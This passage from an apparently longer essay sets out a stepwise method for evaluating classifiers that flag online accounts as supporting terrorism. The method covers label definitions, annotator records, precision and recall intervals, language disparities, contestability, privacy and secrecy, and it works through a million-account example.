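Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, also start from the claim and propose that institutions write a "Validity Case". This sets out the evidence for each claim about people that they rely on, including claims that staff make only in practice. In their example, an employer's model predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. If managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, they are making a claim about character that accurate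 retention forecasts don't support.

A vague claim can also make a tool look better than it is. Corner and Taylor tested two Australian tools and found seven different specifications of the risk that one of them, Radar, was supposed to assess. Radar seemed to predict better than VERA-2R, and they thought one likely reason was that this ambiguity allowed a wider range of outcomes.

In the example, the claim is that the account published a post in the past six months that meets a written definition of support for terrorism. This claim is about content, so the evaluation won't show what the account's owner believes or will do.

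### Step 2: Name who set the reference labels

The evaluator publishes the label's definition, along with who applied it and when. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides a questionnaire that covers much of this. It asks dataset builders for their exact instructions, how they chose and paid annotators, and whether the annotators included members of the communities the resulting model may affect.

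The questionnaire is for crowdsourced data, but most of it would also work for a gang list if "annotator" were replaced with "officer". Answering it honestly for New York's list would have revealed that some officers who proposed names also served as one of the two required sources.

In the example, five annotators who can read the language of each account label it in July 2026.

### Step 3: Score under at least two defensible definitions

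Under definition A, an account is positive if it praises or calls for violence by a listed terrorist group. Under definition B, only a call for such violence counts. The annotators read 200 flagged accounts, chosen at random, and find 120 positives under A and 60 under B. Estimated precision is therefore 60% under A (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%) and 30% under B (24% to 37%). Reading more accounts would narrow both intervals, but precision would still depend on the definition.

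The evaluator should choose the definitions before seeing any results, to avoid trying many and publishing only those that make the classifier look best. Mukundan and colleagues similarly recommend setting standards of evidence before testing where possible. If the law prescribes a definition, a second one is still useful, because readers who reject the legal definition can then see how much the results depend on it.

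### Step 4: Keep each annotator's labels

Suppose that, under definition A, all five annotators labeled 70 of the 120 accounts positive, four labeled another 20 positive, and three labeled the other 30 positive. The classifier's precision is 60% if the label is decided by majority vote, but 45% if a positive label requires at least four votes. If the evaluator keeps the individual labels, anyone can apply a different rule, score the classifier against each annotator, or compare its predictions with the distribution of votes.

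The annotators should also record which post and which group led to each positive label. This takes little time and greatly reduces the work in step 7.

### Step 5: Sample unflagged accounts as well as flagged ones

Reviewing only flagged accounts doesn't show which positives the classifier missed, so the evaluator also draws a random sample of 5,000 from the 999,000 unflagged accounts. Nikolaev and Mattheis, however, thought such a sample would help little when positives are rare. The annotators find 2 positives in the sample under definition A.

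estimated misses = 999,000 × 2 / 5,000 ≈ 400

estimated correct flags = 1,000 × 60% = 600

estimated recall = 600 / (600 + 400) = 60%

The weak point is the count of 2, which could easily have been 0 or 5 by luck. When positives are rare, the number found in a sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number, the probability of finding exactly *k* is e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!. The 95% confidence interval runs between two values of λ:

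- At the upper limit, finding 2 or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025 gives λ = 7.22.
- At the lower limit, finding 2 or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.242.

Each account in the sample represents about 200 unflagged accounts (999,000 / 5,000). The system therefore missed between 48 and 1,443 positives, and its recall is between 29% (600 / 2,043) and 93% (600 / 648).

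*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) describes this way of turning an interval for misses into one for recall. It notes that if the number of correct flags is also an estimate, the interval must allow for that uncertainty. Here, that would widen the interval slightly, and reading all 1,000 flagged accounts would avoid the need to estimate the number.

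A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. The table assumes that positives keep turning up at the same rate.

| Unflagged accounts reviewed | Positives found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 29% to 93% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 43% to 78% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 49% to 71% |
| 100,000 | 40 | 52% to 68% |
| 240,000 | 96 | 55% to 65% |

The last row follows from a formula that Wei and colleagues use. To estimate a rare share *p* to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 96(1 − *p*)/*p* cases. When *p* is 0.04%, that is about 240,000 accounts, nearly a quarter of the unflagged ones.

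Evaluators can easily report an interval that is too narrow. Wei and colleagues estimated that moderators of a Reddit forum for legal advice caught at most 84% of personal attacks, with an interval of 81% to 86%. They also estimated that 1.5% of the visible comments were attacks, which seems to be based on only 6 attacks among 400 labeled comments. An exact interval for 6 in 400 would put recall between about 70% and 93%. Their sampling method would narrow this range somewhat, but not to the five percentage points they reported.

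That method, *stratified sampling*, divides the unflagged cases into groups by a classifier's score, samples each group and weights the results by group size. In Wei and colleagues' simulation, it reduced the labeling needed by up to half. It also reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 in a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025).

Sampling unflagged accounts by score helps less when positives are very rare. Suppose the evaluator samples 2,500 of the 19,000 highest-scoring unflagged accounts and 2,500 of the 980,000 lower-scoring ones, and finds 47 positives in the first group and none in the second. The first group then contains an estimated 357 misses. But finding none among 2,500 is consistent with up to 1,446 misses in the lower-scoring group, so recall could still be as low as 25%.

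The same caution applies to definition B. If neither of the 2 positives under A is positive under B, estimated recall under B is 100%, but the interval runs from 29% to 100% because the system could still have missed about 737 accounts. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that some common formulas wrongly give an interval from 100% to 100% in this situation.

The recall estimate also depends heavily on individual labels. If the annotators changed their minds about one of the 2 missed accounts, estimated recall under A would rise from 60% to 75%. If they wrongly marked one harmless account in every 1,000, the sample would contain about 5 such errors, adding about 1,000 misses to the estimate. A second team should therefore recheck every positive in the unflagged sample and some of the negatives. Annotators shouldn't know which accounts the system flagged, since a flag may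 influence how they read a post.

Overall accuracy again hides these problems. It is about 99.92% under definition A, but a program that flagged nobody would score about 99.9%.

### Step 6: Report errors by language and group

Suppose 900,000 of the accounts are in English and 100,000 are in Arabic. Of the 200 flagged accounts that the annotators read, 150 are in English and 50 in Arabic.

| | English | Arabic |
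|---|---|---|
| Positive under definition A | 102 of 150 | 18 of 50 |
| Precision | 68% | 36% |
| 95% interval | 60% to 75% | 23% to 51% |
| Estimated flags that annotators would not confirm | 240 | 160 |
| Those flags as a share of all accounts in the language | 0.027% | 0.16% |

An Arabic account is about six times as likely as an English one to receive a flag that the annotators would not confirm. The combined precision of 60% does not show this difference.

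The 2 misses are too few to compare recall between languages, so the evaluator should report recall as "not measured" instead of omitting it. Measuring it would require a much larger sample of Arabic accounts.

Comparisons by race or religion are harder because the evaluator usually doesn't know the account owner's race or religion. Guessing them with another classifier would add a second set of disputed labels, so a voluntary survey may be better, even if only some people answer.

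### Step 7: Rescore when definitions or memberships change

Díaz and colleagues ask dataset builders which changes in definitions could make their labels less useful. Mukundan and colleagues would also require the system to be validated again whenever the model, population or workflow changes, and they want a named person to have the power to suspend it.

Suppose a government takes a group off its terrorist list, and 45 of the 120 positive accounts are positive only because they praise that group. If the annotators recorded their reasons, the evaluator can find and change those 45 labels in minutes. Precision under A falls to 75 of 200, or 37.5%. Adding a group takes more work, because the annotators would have had no reason to note praise for it the first time and have to read the negative accounts again.

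Labels about membership need a date for the latest evidence and a date on which they expire unless someone finds more.

### Step 8: Allow "cannot be determined"

Annotators who must answer yes or no sometimes have to guess. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) suggest adding a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*). They compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. Common validation methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for such items.

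Annotators also need a way to report missing information, such as a deleted post that the account was replying to. Suppose the annotators in the example relabel the accounts with "cannot be determined" as an option. They choose it for 30 of the 80 flagged accounts they had called negative and for 10 of the unflagged ones.

Precision under A is then between 60% and 75%, depending on how many of the 30 are positive. A developer who dropped them without saying so would report 71%. The effect on recall is larger, because 10 accounts in the unflagged sample represent about 2,000. Recall could be between 20% and 65%, before allowing for sampling error.

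Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified across the whole range of possibilities. They also insist that uncertainty should not count as proof of something bad about a person. An entry of "cannot be determined" in someone's file should not be treated as a milder form of "terrorist supporter".

### Step 9: Let people contest their labels, and record the outcomes

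*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes what can happen without this step. An algorithm that the Netherlands introduced in 2013 to detect welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to challenge them.

To challenge a label effectively, a person needs notice, reasons and a reviewer who can see the evidence and reverse the decision. Mukundan and colleagues add that the person shouldn't have to disprove an accusation the institution never supported. A man labeled a sympathizer can hardly prove that he isn't one. Any correction must also reach everyone with whom the original label was shared.

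The operator can use the random review from step 3 to check how well this process works. Based on the 50 flagged accounts that the annotators still call negative, about 250 of the 1,000 flags are wrong under A. Suppose the operator notifies all 1,000 people, 100 object and 60 win. Even if all 60 were among the wrong flags, about 190 wrong labels would remain.

### A model report

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies and extracted 730 recommended practices for evaluating AI. A reader deciding whether to trust a flag needs a much shorter report, such as this one on the example.

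| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The account published a post between January and June 2026 that meets the definition. |
| Not measured | Membership, sympathy and future violence |
| System | Version 3, run on July 1, 2026, on 1,000,000 public accounts; 1,000 flagged |
| Definitions | A: praises or calls for violence by a group on the government's list of July 1, 2026. B: calls for such violence. |
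| Reference labels | Majority vote of five annotators who did not know which accounts the system had flagged; individual labels on file |
| Precision | A: 60% (53% to 67%). B: 30% (24% to 37%). Based on 200 flagged accounts. |
| Recall | A: 60% (29% to 93%). B: 100% (29% to 100%). Based on 5,000 unflagged accounts, with 2 positives under A and none under B. |
| Cannot be determined | 30 of the 200 flagged accounts and 10 of the 5,000 unflagged ones, counted as negative above. Counting them as positive could put precision under A as high as 75% or recall as low as 20%. |
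| Languages | Precision under A: 68% in English, 36% in Arabic. Recall by language: not measured. |
| Challenges | 1,000 people notified, 100 objections, 60 labels reversed |
| Rescore | When the list, the definitions or the system changes, and by January 2027 at the latest |

Someone who reads only this table can see that the system's recall is nearly unknown and that its Arabic flags are usually unconfirmed.

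### Cost and privacy

If five annotators each spend five minutes on every account, reading 5,000 accounts takes them about 2,100 hours in total, roughly a year's work for one person. Reading 240,000 accounts would take one person about 50 years. Wei and colleagues also point out that a very expensive reporting duty could interfere disproportionately with a company's right under EU law to conduct its business.

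Not every operator should have to report a precise recall figure, because that requires reviewing a larger sample. Operators should still measure precision, since reading 200 flagged accounts takes only about 83 hours. An operator that can't review the larger sample can publish its recall estimate with a wide interval and stop claiming that its system finds most terrorist supporters.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because nearly all of the 5,000 unflagged people have done nothing to attract suspicion. The evaluator asks strangers to read their posts for signs of extremism, and a larger sample exposes more people. The operator's software already scans all million accounts, but many people would object more to a human reader, especially one who works for the police.

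The evaluator can reduce the harm by using only public posts, removing names and employing annotators who have no role in enforcement. A rule written in advance should also bar the operator from acting on what the annotators find, perhaps with an exception for an imminent threat to someone's life. Without this rule, the evaluation would become a way of investigating people at random.

Examining private messages, or police files on people nobody suspects, may be too intrusive even with these precautions. If so, the evaluator should report recall as unknown. Mukundan and colleagues argue that institutions with limited access to people's circumstances should restrict how far they rely on an inference, rather than claim a right to unlimited personal data.

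### Secrecy

Publishing the phrases and account features that trigger a flag could help terrorists avoid detection, since they could stop using them. Security agencies may make this argument against publishing an evaluation, but it is much less plausible for the definition, the sample sizes and the error rates, because knowing that precision is 36% in Arabic, for example, wouldn't show anyone how to avoid detection.

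The handling of Corner and Taylor's study is a reason to doubt broad claims of secrecy. The Australian government said national security prevented the study's release, but later released all 270-odd pages with minimal redactions, according to the news report in the AI Incident Database. This suggests that someone outside the agency, with a security clearance, should decide which parts stay secret, though one case doesn't prove that other agencies exaggerate.

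Secrecy is hardest to reconcile with step 9, because people can't effectively challenge evidence they aren't allowed to see. If an agency can't disclose enough for a person to respond, it can still use a flag as a lead for further investigation, but it should not use it as grounds for a penalty.

### Whether evaluation makes the label look legitimate

Some critics would object to evaluating these classifiers at all, because citing confidence intervals makes a label like "terrorist supporter" look scientific and may shift debate from whether to automate it to how to raise precision. Wang and colleagues examined eight systems that predict people's futures and found the same flaws across them, including gaps between what developers want to predict and what they can measure. They argue that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer can show how they avoid these flaws.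 Their argument is about predicting future outcomes, so it applies most directly to classifiers for future violence.

One reply is that critics need evaluations too. Without a random review of flagged accounts, nobody could show that reviewers don't confirm most Arabic flags, and the operator could keep quoting 99.92% accuracy. Wang and colleagues themselves publish a rubric that helps community groups challenge developers' claims. Mukundan and colleagues would let institutions test a system under safeguards without permitting them to use it for disputed decisions, so testing need not lead to deployment.

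These replies are only partly convincing. Many officials will remember that someone evaluated the system and forget what the evaluation found, and Mukundan and colleagues concede that a completed template provides no assurance. It would help to decide first whether the system should exist, and only then measure it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers questions about validity for discussing that decision. But no evaluation can answer an objection to punishing lawful speech, which would still stand if precision were 100%.

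### When a classifier cannot be validated for its use

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation protocol for AI systems, first has evaluators check whether the requested measurement is defined for the case. If a government can't say what makes someone an ally of a "far-left terrorist" group, for example, an evaluator has nothing to test. Mukundan and colleagues would require an institution making such a claim to reformulate or withdraw it.

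Other claims are clear enough, but the available data can't test them. For sympathy, Mukundan and colleagues' algebra shows why. Let *p*(*o*) be the share of people who show an observable pattern *o*, such as sharing a group's videos. Let *q*(*z*|*o*) be the share of those people who have a hidden attitude *z*. The values of *q* for all possible attitudes add up to 1, so

sum over *z* of *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z*|*o*) = *p*(*o*),

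whatever the values of *q* are. If 500 people share the videos, the data look the same whether 50 or 450 of them sympathize with the group. Screening another million accounts would not help. Interviews might, although people who fear deportation have good reason to hide their views.

More data of the same kind also won't help when the only reference labels are the operator's own past decisions, as with a gang list. Terrorism offenses are rare, as CREST's *Extremist risk assessment* notes, so predictions of future violence are hard to test. A small agency might wait decades for enough cases to test its tool.

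A finding that a classifier can't be validated should specify the use it applies to, because a system that is unacceptable for one purpose can be acceptable for another. The findings for the million-account example might be as follows.

| Proposed use | Finding |
|---|---|
| Choosing which accounts moderators read first | Supported, if moderators judge the posts themselves |
| Advertising that the system finds most such accounts | Not yet supported, because recall could be 29% or lower; a larger sample and fewer undetermined cases might settle it |
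| Suspending accounts without human review | Not supported, because up to 40% of flags are wrong under definition A and about 70% under B |
| Revoking visas for sympathy with terrorism | Cannot be validated with this evidence, which concerns only posts |

An agency that accepts the last finding may go back to having officials read accounts and decide. Mukundan and colleagues point out that human alternatives need equivalent scrutiny. An official who infers sympathy from the same posts has the same gap in the evidence, and there is usually no record of how often the official is wrong.
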